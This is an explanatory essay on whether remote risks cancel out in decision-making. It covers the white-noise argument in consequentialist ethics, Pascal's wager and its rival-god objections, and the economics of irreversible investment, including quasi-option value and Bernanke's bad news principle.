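# When small risks do not cancel out: one-sided losses, irreversible choices and outcomes that cannot get worse

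## The claim that remote risks cancel out, and what it assumes

Almost any act carries some tiny chance of leading to a catastrophe. According to a common argument in ethics and decision theory, people may leave such chances out of their decisions, because each far-fetched way in which an act could cause a disaster has an equally likely counterpart in which it prevents one or does great good. Philosophers usually speak of remote effects "cancelling out", or of a symmetry between them. The name "white-noise argument" comes from the statistical term for a series of random values that average to zero and do not help predict one another. On this view, remote possibilities make the foreseeable results of an act harder to make out but do not change them.

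Critics answer that remote effects are often lopsided. An act has an asymmetric downside when its possible losses are larger, or harder to undo, than its possible gains, and in that case its remote effects need not average to zero. Versions of this dispute appear in the literature on Pascal's wager, the economics of irreversible decisions, environmental law and recent philosophical work on tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. The dispute also matters in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that whether someone who wants to do good should put near or distant effects first may depend on how much weight she gives to small probabilities of extreme outcomes.

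### Kagan's version

The argument usually appears as a defence of consequentialism, the view that people should judge acts mainly or only by their consequences. Shelly Kagan (1998) gives a short, clear version in *Normative Ethics*. Earlier in the book, he says that all of an act's results count, and that side effects and long-term results matter as much as immediate ones. This exposes consequentialism to what he calls perhaps its most common objection, in a passage that Cowen (2006) quotes at length in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*. The objection is that nobody can know the whole future. An act that looked right on all the available evidence may still have horrible results, and its effects continue through history, so it seems that nobody can ever say whether any act was right.

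In reply, Kagan concedes that there is always a very small chance of some unforeseen disaster, but says there is also a corresponding very small chance that the act will lead to something "fantastically wonderful". If there is no reason to expect either, the two possibilities "cancel each other out as we try to decide how to act". This reasoning does not apply to someone who has a reason to expect the disaster. Kagan's claim here is also about deliberation, and he does not predict that the good and bad surprises will actually balance in the end.

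A popular form of the objection is that a child whose life someone saves might grow up to be the next Hitler. *Cluelessness*, a page from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two answers. The first is that the chance is too low to have much effect. The second is that the child might equally be the next Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist whom the page credits with saving hundreds of millions of lives. Only the second is the white-noise argument. A low probability alone is little reason to ignore a risk, because a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths still amounts to ten deaths on average, more than the one life saved. Ignoring the risk would be justified if an equal chance of an equally large benefit offset it.

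### The hurricane, and the formal statement

"On average" here means in expected value, the standard tool for comparing risky acts. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A one-in-ten chance of gaining 50, and otherwise gaining nothing, has an expected value of 5.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves uses this tool to state the argument precisely. Her example starts from the butterfly in Texas whose wingbeat may cause a hurricane in Bangladesh. Moving one's hand to the left might also cause a hurricane, by disturbing the air and setting off a long chain of causes. The hurricane might leave many people homeless, their anger might start an uprising, and the uprising might bring democratic reforms. But keeping the hand still might have the same effects instead, and there is no reason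 to think one story more likely than the other.

Let V(A) be the value of everything that follows from act A. What matters for a choice between A1 and A2 is the difference V(A1) − V(A2), and its expected value has two parts:

expected difference = F + R

F is the contribution of foreseeable effects and R is the contribution of remote ones. The white-noise argument amounts to the claim that R = 0, so the choice depends only on F.

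Greaves reaches that result by pairing possibilities. Take two possible futures, E1 with the extra hurricane and E2 without it. Let p be the probability that A1 would lead to E1 and A2 to E2, and let q be the probability of the reverse. The pair then adds

(p − q) × [V(E1) − V(E2)]

to R. If p equals q, the product is zero even when the difference between the two futures is immense. Nobody has to know whether the hurricane would be a good or a bad thing on the whole, which is fortunate, given the uprising and the reforms. The step from "no reason to favour either" to "equally probable" relies on a form of the principle of indifference, which James Lenman and many others reject and which Greaves defends for cases like this one.

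She also defines "foreseeable" more broadly than the word suggests. An effect that is extremely unlikely whichever act one chooses still counts as foreseeable if the choice changes its probability in a definite way. If a new dam raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic flood from one in a million to two in a million, the flood is remote in the everyday sense, but it belongs in F, and Greaves's argument does not justify ignoring it. Casual uses of the white-noise argument often go wrong by treating "very unlikely" as if it meant "equally likely either way".

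The verdict can depend on where the line between F and R falls. Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, recalls telling a friend in 2005 that safer seat belts are good because they prevent injuries, and that "we can assume the unknowns cancel out". He then imagines a later self who keeps pointing out effects the younger one had left among the unknowns. People who survive crashes eat more chickens and fish, which looks bad for animals. Safer cars also mean more driving and more parking lots, which replace land where wild animals would have led short and painful lives, so the balance turns positive again. But more driving also means more greenhouse gases and perhaps more political instability, which turns it negative. At each stage the younger Tomasik assumes that everything still unexamined sums to zero, and reaches a new conclusion with the same confidence.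 The dialogue is an argument against treating whatever one has not yet looked into as noise. It does not refute the case of the hand and the hurricane, where nobody can name a consideration that favours either act.

### What cancels and what does not

An older argument for ignoring remote effects assumes that they fade. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared them to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, and G. E. Moore had made a similar suggestion in 1903. Greaves finds this implausible. Helping an old lady across the road delays both people by a few seconds and, through them, many others. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of helping the old lady. The white-noise argument has the advantage that it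 doesn't require remote effects to fade. They may be far larger than foreseeable effects, as long as their expected difference is zero.

However, the effects themselves need not cancel. White noise averages to zero, but its running total drifts away from zero. Greaves illustrates this with a random walk in which each step is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, and is about 80 after 10,000 steps and about 800 after a million. In a set of lecture slides, Greaves writes that the average net effect is zero but its average size is nowhere near zero. A post on the forum LessWrong about *massive consequences* similarly describes ordinary choices as a small positive value plus a random value of very high variance.

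Elgin (2015), in *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences*, uses this to object to Kagan, whom he reads as assuming that unforeseen good and bad consequences roughly balance out. In Elgin's model, the foreseeable consequences of act A are better than those of act B by 10 units of value, and each act also has 1,000 unforeseen consequences that are as likely to be good as bad. The chance that B turns out better is then more than 40 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as the number of unforeseen consequences grows. Elgin concludes that someone who acts on foreseeable consequences does well barely more reliably than someone who acts at random.

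The calculation is correct, and it undermines any claim to know which act will turn out best. It does not undermine the claim about expected value, for a reason that Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, had already illustrated with a story about prisoners. A dictator lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner named Smith lives or dies. The fate of a second prisoner, Jones, depends on that decision and on a coin toss whose result the visitor will never learn. On heads Jones shares Smith's fate, and on tails he gets the opposite. Choosing life for Smith saves an expected 1.5 lives, and choosing death saves 0.5. If a third prisoner, Wilson, is added under the same rule with his own coin, the expected numbers become 2 and 1. But there is a one-in-four chance that both coins land tails, in which case sparing Smith saves one person and condemning him would have saved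 two.

Norcross extends the case to seven million other prisoners. Sparing Smith is then only slightly more likely than not to save more people overall, but its expected advantage is still exactly one life, and he thinks the choice is as clear as it was with two. He admits that real decisions do not come with probabilities of exactly 1 and 0.5. The coins in his example guarantee that the other risks balance, but in a real decision someone has to argue that they do, and that argument can take either of two forms that are easy to confuse.

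### Two kinds of symmetry

In Greaves's example, a hurricane is as likely if the hand moves as if it stays still. This is symmetry between acts, where a remote outcome has the same probability whichever act one chooses and so doesn't affect the comparison. Kagan's passage concerns a single act that has a small chance of disaster and a small chance of something wonderful. This symmetry between good and bad requires the two outcomes to match in both probability and size.

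A remote risk can cancel out because both acts carry it or because an equally likely gain offsets it, and only the second kind of cancelling depends on how large gains can be. Suppose act A carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000, which lowers its expected value by 1. If act B carries the same risk, its expected value also falls by 1, and the comparison between the acts does not change. This would be true even if the loss were a thousand times greater. Now suppose that only A carries the risk, but that A also has a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 1,000,000. The two possibilities add −1 and +1 to A's expected value, for a net of zero. If gains cannot exceed 100,000, however, an equally likely gain adds at most 0.1, and the net is −0.9.

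| Remote possibilities, each with probability one in a million | Act A | Act B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1,000,000 under both acts | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Loss of 1,000,000 and gain of 1,000,000 under A only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of 1,000,000 and gain of 100,000 under A only | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Loss of 1,000,000 and gain of 100,000 under both acts | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

With an asymmetric downside, an act's remote good and bad outcomes therefore don't cancel out, but the remote prospects of two acts still do if they are exactly the same. Whether the asymmetry changes a decision depends on the acts' foreseeable consequences. If A has a foreseeable advantage of 2 over B, a remote contribution of −0.9 leaves A ahead, but if the advantage is 0.5, B is better by 0.4.

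For risks to cancel out, their probabilities must match more closely as the stakes rise. An extra one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 lowers expected value by 1, and so does an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of losing a trillion. Someone who relies on symmetry between acts when the possible loss is very large is therefore claiming that the probabilities match to many decimal places. That claim is reasonable for the moving hand, because every story about one act has a matching story about the other, but it would need evidence for a new technology or a change of policy.

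Cowen describes a case in which one symmetry holds and the other fails. A suicide bomber is about to detonate a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. Stopping him will change who is born in later generations and may bring a future Hitler into the world, but letting him proceed will also change who is born, so the two acts are on a par in that respect. The explosion would have other remote effects that have no counterpart if he is stopped, including further attacks on other cities, wider panic and perhaps the beginning of a general collapse. Cowen allows that the explosion might conceivably lead to disarmament, but denies that it creates any new good possibility large enough to offset the destruction and what may follow from it.

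A loosely described act can also include both good and bad possibilities. In an example from *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2024), entering a pub at one millisecond rather than the next leads to a line of moral saints and geniuses instead of a line of monsters. Hájek uses the example to argue that there is no fact about which history would have followed had one gone to the pub. It leaves open whether the nightmarish outcomes are as likely as the wonderful ones, or as far from the middle.

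*Chaos and Constraints* accepts that the unpredictable benefits and harms of an act are about equal on average. People could therefore ignore them if a benefit could always justify a harm of the same size, but many moral theories deny that it can. They hold, for instance, that a surgeon may not take one healthy person's organs to save five patients. Under such theories, a harm and an equal benefit do not simply cancel out.

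### Floors, ceilings and states without exit

The limit of 100,000 on gains in the example is a ceiling, the best value an outcome can have, and a floor is the worst. There may be no ceiling or no floor, and where both exist they need not be equally far from the present position. If the ceiling is close and the floor is distant, remote chances of good and bad outcomes don't cancel out, and the imbalance favours caution. If the floor is closer than the ceiling, the imbalance favours taking the gamble. For example, if losses stop at 100,000 and gains run to 1,000,000, a one-in-a-million chance of each adds a net 0.9 to the expected value, and the gamble looks attractive.

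An absorbing state is a condition that nobody can leave after entering it, such as death, extinction or, for a gambler without credit, bankruptcy. People often confuse it with a floor, which is the worst possible outcome. Extinction is an absorbing state because it is permanent, but it may not be the floor. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that worlds worse than extinction are likely enough to keep extinction out of the extreme tail of bad outcomes.

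### Four assumptions

The claim that remote risks cancel out, so a decision-maker can ignore them, depends on four assumptions. Critics dispute each one in later debates.

For remote risks to cancel out, the probabilities on each side must be equal. When the stakes are large, even slightly stronger evidence for one side stops the risks from cancelling out. It is doubtful that the probabilities are equal when there are real but conflicting reasons on both sides.

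If the argument relies on symmetry between good and bad outcomes, the possible gains and losses must also be equal in size. This condition fails when things are already close to as good or as bad as they can get. It also fails on any view that gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same amount.

The claim that remote risks cancel out assumes that there is no chance to learn something and respond to it. If better information is coming, an act that keeps later choices open can be worth more than one that leads into an absorbing state (one that cannot be left), even if the two look equal when the decision is treated as final today.

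Finally, the sum that gives the expected value must converge to a finite number. Suppose an act offers a gain of 2 and a loss of 2, each with probability 1/4, a gain and a loss of 4, each with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each gain adds 1/2 to the sum and each loss subtracts 1/2, so every pair cancels. But adding the same terms in a different order, with two gains for every loss, gives a total that grows without limit.

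## Pascal's wager and the reply that every god has an opposite (from 1670)

An early dispute over whether remote possibilities cancel out was about the existence of God. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal left notes for a defence of Christianity when he died in 1662, and editors published them in 1670 as the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). In one note he argues that people should believe in God, or at least try to, because belief is the best bet. He offers no proof that God exists and writes that "reason can decide nothing here". But he argues that everyone has to live either as if God exists or as if he does not, and that the possible prize for choosing God is infinite.

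In one of the note's several arguments, Pascal sets the probability that God exists at 1/2, presumably because reason cannot decide. The white-noise argument takes the same step. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls Pascal's assignment "a monstrous premiss", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. The entry gives the example of a lottery ticket, which either wins or does not, though nobody should conclude that it has an even chance of winning.

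Pascal's best-known argument does not depend on that premise. Let p be the probability that God exists, which can be any value above zero, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be finite values for the ordinary burdens and pleasures of life.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | finite |

Any positive p multiplied by infinity is infinite, so wagering for God is the better bet however small p is. Pascal knew that few people can believe something at will. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, therefore takes "wagering for God" to mean a lasting way of life that fosters belief.

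### Diderot's imam and the god who rewards unbelief

Nothing in Pascal's table offsets the infinite prize. In 1746 the French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that "an Imam could reason just as well this way", which became the model for what philosophers call the many-gods objection. If a god who saves only Muslims is also possible, following Islam has infinite expected value too.

Later writers showed how easy it is to add rival gods to the list. J. L. Mackie (1982) suggested that Anabaptists, Mormons, Sunni Muslims or worshippers of Kali or Odin might be the only people saved. James Cargile (1966) imagined a different god for every real number, each of whom likes contemplating that number more than anything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, such a rival threatens the wager only if it offers an infinite reward, since a finite one would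 count for nothing beside Pascal's, and if the worshippers of one god lose the other's reward. Kali and Odin do not seem to offer an infinite reward.

Diderot's remark supports unbelief less than it seems to. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan draws up a table with one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected value, while the value of unbelief is finite, so unbelief is still the worst bet. Adding a god who saves everyone helps the unbeliever only a little. Unbelief then has infinite expected value too, but an unbeliever is saved only if that god exists, while a Christian or Muslim is also saved if the god of their own religion exists.

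To answer the wager, the unbeliever needs an exact opposite of Pascal's God, one who saves people without religious belief and annihilates the rest. Duncan reports that the philosopher Jeff Jordan traces this reply to Leslie Stephen in 1898. Mackie used it too, and Michael Martin (1983) described a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him. The unbeliever does not have to think that any such god exists, because any probability above zero is enough to give unbelief an infinite expected value too.

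### An undefined sum is not zero

The two gods do not cancel out. Suppose that the first, with probability p, gives believers infinite happiness and the second, with probability q, gives them infinite misery. The expected value of belief then contains p × ∞ − q × ∞, which is ∞ − ∞ and therefore undefined. Pascal says that adding one to infinity changes nothing, so ∞ + 1 = ∞. If ∞ − ∞ were zero, subtracting infinity from both sides of that equation would give 1 = 0.

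The white-noise argument works only if the remote effects of an act add zero to its expected value, so that the choice depends on the foreseeable effects. If the remote part is undefined, the whole sum is undefined, whatever the foreseeable effects are. Opposite gods with infinite powers therefore don't justify ignoring religion, because a person who maximises expected value has no way to rank any two acts that both gods would judge.

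If the gods only reward and never punish, belief and unbelief both have infinite expected value, but Duncan shows why that does not make them equally good choices. He imagines an urn with a million marbles, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket pays infinite happiness if someone draws a black marble, and the other pays the same if someone draws the white one. Both tickets have infinite expected value, but anyone would take the first.

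### Coins, dice and a glass of beer

A separate objection needs no rival gods at all. Richard Jeffrey noticed the basic point in 1983, Antony Duff made it into an objection to Pascal in 1986, and Hájek developed it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected value is

½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite amount) = ∞

The coin toss is therefore as good as an outright wager for God, and so is a plan to wager for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies. Hájek adds that someone who ignores Pascal and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, and so does someone who practises devil worship. So every act has the same infinite expected value, and Pascal's premises don't favour belief over any other act.

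Bradley Monton replied in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* (2011). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a person whose coin lands tails is back at the start and has the same reason to toss again. Heads will eventually come up with probability 1, so the mixed strategy ends in belief. A critic named Robertson found an exception in which the person rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, and the chance of ever getting the winning number is only 1/2. Hájek's paper already contained a more basic answer, that whatever the person does after tails still has infinite expected value, so tails gives no new reason to toss.

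The problem also affects people who reject the wager. If they give even a tiny probability to Pascal having described the decision correctly, they must multiply that probability by infinity, and all their acts then tie in expected value too.

George Schlesinger proposed repairing the wager with an extra rule that, among options with infinite expected value, people should choose the one most likely to win the prize. Hájek finds the rule plausible but points out that Pascal never states it. Another repair is to make the prize finite but so large that it outweighs everything else even for the most sceptical person who gives God any real chance. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is then worth about half as much as wagering outright. But a finite prize conflicts with Pascal's theology, because it could always be larger, and Pascal thought of salvation as the best possible thing.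 Hájek argues that every version of the wager faces this dilemma. Others have replied that a larger number on a scale need not correspond to any reward a human being could enjoy.

### Whether hell makes the wager stronger

Pascal's table has an infinite gain but no infinite loss. Martin and some other readers think he meant damnation to be infinitely bad. Hájek reads him as giving it a finite value, since Pascal says God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect. The question also matters for arguments for caution, many of which rest on a possible unlimited loss with no matching gain.

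With one god and no rivals, the expected values are as follows.

| | Infinite heaven only | Infinite hell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to end in belief | ∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Could end either way, as with a coin toss | ∞ | −∞ | undefined |
| Certain to end in unbelief | finite | −∞ | −∞ |

Hell alone would give a better argument than heaven alone if belief were certain to last. The coin toss ties with belief in the first column, but in the second it is as bad as unbelief, and only belief escapes an infinite expected loss. But a person who sets out to believe may lose faith before dying, just as a devil worshipper may find it. Given that chance, everyone is in the middle row with the coin toss, and all acts tie at minus infinity.

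A version with both heaven and hell infinite fares the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this version appears valid and keeps Pascal's idea of salvation as the best thing conceivable. *A Thoroughly Modern Wager* also argues that anyone who counts salvation as infinitely good should, for consistency, count damnation as infinitely bad. But the sum is again undefined for a believer who might lapse. The objection from rival gods is equally damaging in all three columns, since a god who damns believers is as easy to imagine as one who damns unbelievers.

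### Finite stakes, and the condition p = q

The sums become manageable when the prize is finite. Let N be the value of salvation, p the probability of a god who gives it only to believers, and q the probability of an opposite god who gives it only to unbelievers. Belief then has an expected prize of pN and unbelief has one of qN. The difference is

(p − q)N

This is zero only if p = q. Duncan derives the same result and includes the worldly losses from belief. If these losses total c, belief is the better bet when p − q is greater than c/N. As N grows, c/N shrinks towards zero, so the decision depends on which god is more probable.

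Suppose belief reduces happiness by 10 units and salvation is worth a trillion. Duncan gives an example in which p, the probability of Pascal's god, is 0.00002 and q, the probability of an opposite god, is 0.00001. Both gods are very unlikely, but the difference between their probabilities is worth ten million units, a million times the loss from believing. To bring that advantage down to 10 units, the critic would have to raise q to 0.00001999999. Even if the opposite god were 99 percent as likely as Pascal's, the advantage would still be far larger than the loss. The later puzzle of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward, depends on the same kind of multiplication.

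The formula can also include hell. If each god also inflicts a loss of M on the people he rejects, the difference becomes (p − q)(N + M). The stakes are higher, but belief still has the higher expected value only if p is greater than q. If only the first god punishes, belief gains a further pM, so the critic's opposite god has to match the first god's punishment as well as his reward.

The formula assumes that both gods offer the same N, but rival sects might try to outbid each other by promising more. Duncan answers that N means only that salvation is beyond comparison with worldly goods, not that it has an exact value, so a sect gains nothing by naming a larger number.

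### Whether opposite gods are equally probable

Defenders of the wager have mostly argued that p is greater than q. Jordan dismisses the more outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". James Franklin says that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of about 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka objects that such readers knew of Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the old Greek and Roman religions, and could easily have imagined more.

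William Lycan and Schlesinger (1989) appeal to simplicity. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. An "absolutely perfect" god is simple because all his other traditional qualities follow from his perfection. A god with a favourite number needs an extra detail that nothing explains, which makes him less probable.

This is a good reason to give Cargile's gods little weight. It is a weaker reply to the god who rewards unbelief, because Duncan argues that a perfect god would not grant salvation based on people's innocent beliefs. Philip Quinn had defended the practice, arguing that nobody deserves an infinite reward, so a god who withholds one does no injustice. Duncan compares such a god to a teacher who gives Halloween sweets to every child except one with red hair. The teacher treats that child unfairly even though none of the children had earned any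 sweets.

That argument lowers p and q together, so Duncan compares them on two other grounds. Scripture supports the god who saves Christians, but Duncan regards it as very weak evidence. The god who saves sceptics has a moral advantage, because the wager is addressed to people who lack sufficient evidence for God, and a god who rewards them for withholding belief is at least rewarding a virtue. Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh these considerations finely enough to say which god is more likely, and concludes that the wager requires neither belief nor unbelief.

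His conclusion depends heavily on his low opinion of scripture, and a reader who trusts the Gospels more will put p above q and find that the wager succeeds. Even on his own terms, he has argued only that nobody can tell whether p − q is positive or negative, not that p equals q. When N is enormous, (p − q)N may then be a large amount in either direction. His discussion of two morally flawed gods, one who favours Christians and one who favours sceptics, is a closer parallel to Greaves's hand and hurricane. No scripture or moral argument supports either god, so there is no reason to think one more likely than the other.

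Duncan criticizes the wager but rejects what he calls the "ambitious" many-gods objection, which holds that an opposite god defeats Pascal's argument as long as that god's probability is not zero. Schlesinger and Jordan, who defend the wager, also hold that the relative probabilities matter. A critic who invents an opposite god has shown at most that its probability is greater than zero, and still needs evidence, or a real symmetry between the two cases, to show that it equals the probability of Pascal's God. Later critics of precaution who answer one imagined catastrophe with another need the same kind of support to show that the two are equally probable.

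## Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting (1974 to 2000)

In 1974 economists found a reason for caution that applies even when a gain and a loss are equally probable and equally large. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year on what he called the irreversibility effect, studied projects that nobody can undo, such as developing a wilderness. They assumed that the decision-maker cares only about expected value and will learn more about the consequences later. The prospect of learning strengthens the case for waiting, because someone who waits can use the new information to decide whether to build.

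### A dam that nobody can remove

Suppose a dam in a wild valley yields 10 as soon as it is built. Later it brings either a further gain of 30 or a loss of 30, with equal probability. These later outcomes cancel out, so building now has an expected value of 10. Someone who relied on the white-noise argument would ignore the later outcomes and build.

If the builder waits, she gives up the 10. But if she learns what the later outcome will be before she decides, she will build only if it is good. She then gets 30 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of 15. Waiting is better by 5, even though the dam's later gain and loss are equally likely and equally large. They would cancel out if she had to accept both, but waiting lets her avoid the loss.

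The same reasoning applies to remote risks. Suppose the dam has a one-in-a-million chance of a further gain of 30 million, an equal chance of a loss of 30 million, and otherwise no later effect. Building now is still worth 10, but waiting is worth 30 if the builder will find out in time which case she is in. Few investigations can detect a one-in-a-million disaster in advance, so this condition is hard to meet. But the argument does not depend on an unlimited loss or a risk of ruin.

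A general formula shows what the decision depends on. Let B be the immediate gain, G the later gain, which has probability p, and L the later loss, which has probability 1 − p. Then

value of building now = B + pG − (1 − p)L

value of waiting = pG

advantage of waiting = (1 − p)L − B

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) derives this result from a version of Arrow and Fisher's model. The result doesn't always favour waiting. If the dam yielded 20 at once instead of 10, building now would be better by 5. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits but is no reason to reject it outright, and that people should weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

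### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher called the gain from keeping the choice open "quasi-option value". It is the value of waiting when the decision-maker will learn something before the later choice, minus its value when they will not. A builder who waits and learns nothing faces a dam with an expected value of zero, so waiting is worth 0 to her. With learning, waiting is worth 15, so the quasi-option value is 15.

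Arrow and Fisher introduced quasi-option value as a correction to subtract from the value of development. An analyst who ignores what he could learn by waiting compares 10 for building with 0 for waiting and recommends building. If he subtracts the quasi-option value of 15 from the 10, he gets −5 and recommends waiting.

Quasi-option value measures only what learning adds to the value of waiting, so in this model it is positive even when building now is the right choice. Here it is 15, while the advantage of waiting over building now is 5. According to Fisher and Hanemann, the economist A. Myrick Freeman confused the two in a 1984 article and so denied that quasi-option value is always positive.

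Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, points out that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The builder's best option is worth 10 without information and 15 with it, so she should pay at most 5 to find out what the dam will do. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that analysts cannot estimate quasi-option value separately and add it to a list of benefits. Analysts have to calculate it by working through the whole decision, including what the builder would do after each piece of news. It corrects the common error in cost-benefit analysis of replacing an uncertain quantity with its average even though someone will be able to respond to the actual figure.

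Cass Sunstein later drew on this value of keeping options open for his irreversible-harm principle in environmental law.

### The bad news principle

The later gain G appears in both the value of building and the value of waiting, but cancels out of the difference between them. In the table, the gain and the loss change one at a time.

| Later gain or loss, equally likely | Build now | Wait without learning | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Advantage of waiting with learning |
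|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30 or −30 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| +50 or −30 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| +30 or −50 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Raising the good result to 50 makes the dam more attractive, but waiting is still better by 5. Worsening the bad result to −50 increases the advantage of waiting to 15.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke, later chair of the US Federal Reserve, found the same asymmetry in business investment. He derives the rule that an investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay is greater than the expected mistake. The expected mistake is the probability that new information will reveal the commitment as a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake. For the dam, delay costs 10 and the expected mistake is ½ × 30 = 15, so the builder should wait.

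The 1983 published version calls this the "bad news principle". Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why good news has no effect. If good news arrives, the investor who committed early and the one who waited both own the project and earn the same profits from then on. Their results differ only before the good news arrives, or if it never does. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck demonstrate the principle with a two-period model in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, and Maoz extends it to profits that rise and fall over many periods. He finds that a price ceiling that reduces only very high profits can lower a project's value without changing the point at which a firm should invest.

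Under this principle, Bernanke notes, an investor should sometimes postpone a project with an enormous expected value yet start a barely profitable one at once. If the dam's good result were 1,000 and its bad result −30, building now would be worth 495, but waiting would be worth 500. A second project that yields 3 now and later gains or loses 5 is worth 3 if started immediately but only 2.5 after a wait.

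Bernanke's main example is an economy that imports energy, just after its suppliers have formed a cartel. Investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy, which will be very profitable if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which earn a moderate profit either way. Both kinds always earn something, and idle money earns nothing. Investors may still buy neither for a while, because each purchase is permanent and they will soon know more about the cartel. If the cartel survives long enough, they spend all their savings on energy-saving machines at once. Bernanke's result holds even for investors who enjoy risk.

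There is some evidence that firms behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with decisions by Canadian copper mines to expand capacity, and finds that it explains the size and timing of the investments well. But mine owners can follow the price of copper every day, and nobody has such good information about most remote catastrophes.

The bad news principle also assumes that the good outcome will still be fully available after the wait. If a delay let a competitor take part of the market and cut the dam's later gain from 30 to 18, waiting would be worth only 9 and building now would be better. When delay reduces the gain in this way, the size of the gain affects the decision. A larger gain strengthens the case for building at once, because the builder would lose more by waiting.

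### What the builder can learn, and how

Waiting has no advantage if the builder will learn nothing before she has to choose. In the dam example, she would give up 10 and face the same even gamble later. Bernanke says that uncertainty has no effect on the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve what is unknown.

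The white-noise argument still holds for Greaves's example of the moving hand. Nobody will ever find out whether moving it would cause a hurricane, so there is no point in keeping it still to wait for evidence.

Unreliable information has a smaller effect than perfect information. Suppose that the builder receives a forecast that is correct with probability r, whichever outcome is coming. If she builds only after a favourable forecast, waiting is worth

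½ × [30r − 30(1 − r)] = 15(2r − 1)

This is more than 10 only if r is greater than 5/6, so a forecast that is right four times out of five would not justify the wait, even though it is far better than guessing.

The builder may also have to start the project to learn about it. Freeman made this objection to Arrow and Fisher, and J. R. Miller and F. Lad made it independently. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this need strengthens the case for some development. They give the example of oil off the California coast, where companies may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. But they think such cases are unusual in environmental disputes. For example, botanists can study the medicinal uses of a valley's plants without flooding the valley.

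Even when the builder can learn only by building, a small trial may be enough. Suppose that the dam can be built in parts, with gains and losses in proportion to its size, and that building a tenth of it would reveal how the whole would turn out. The builder gets 1 at once from the trial. If the news is good, she completes the dam and gains 30, and if it is bad, she stops and loses 3. The trial is therefore worth 1 + 15 − 1.5 = 14.5, much more than the 10 from building everything now. A trial is worth less when more of the dam must be built to learn the outcome, and one that had to cover nine-tenths of the valley would be worth only 10.5.

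### Precaution can be irreversible too

In the dam example, only the risky option is irreversible. In many real decisions, the precaution is also hard to undo. Pindyck (1998, published in a journal in 2000) points out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that a policy against pollution may force power companies to install equipment they cannot resell, so the money is lost if the pollution turns out to be harmless. This favours waiting before imposing the policy. But pollution may also do permanent damage, which favours acting now, because a later policy could not undo it.

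Suppose a coastal town can build a sea wall for 20, either this year or next, and will find out in the meantime whether it needs one. The chance that it does is one half. Building now costs 20 for certain. Waiting costs 10 on average, plus the expected flood damage during the year. Building now is therefore cheaper only if that expected damage is more than 10. Flood harm and spending on a useless wall are both irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not settle when to build.

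In Pindyck's models, the cost of the policy has the larger effect, and more uncertainty always means a longer delay. He explains that adopting a policy commits society to its whole future cost, while waiting another month adds only a month of pollution. In his simplest model, the social cost of pollution changes randomly over time. Without uncertainty, society should adopt the policy once the expected damage it would prevent equals its cost. Uncertainty raises that threshold to the cost multiplied by a factor that depends on how variable the damage is. If the discount rate is 4 percent a year and the damage has no upward or downward trend, Pindyck's formula gives a factor of about 1.4 for a yearly volatility of 10 percent and exactly 2 for 20 percent.

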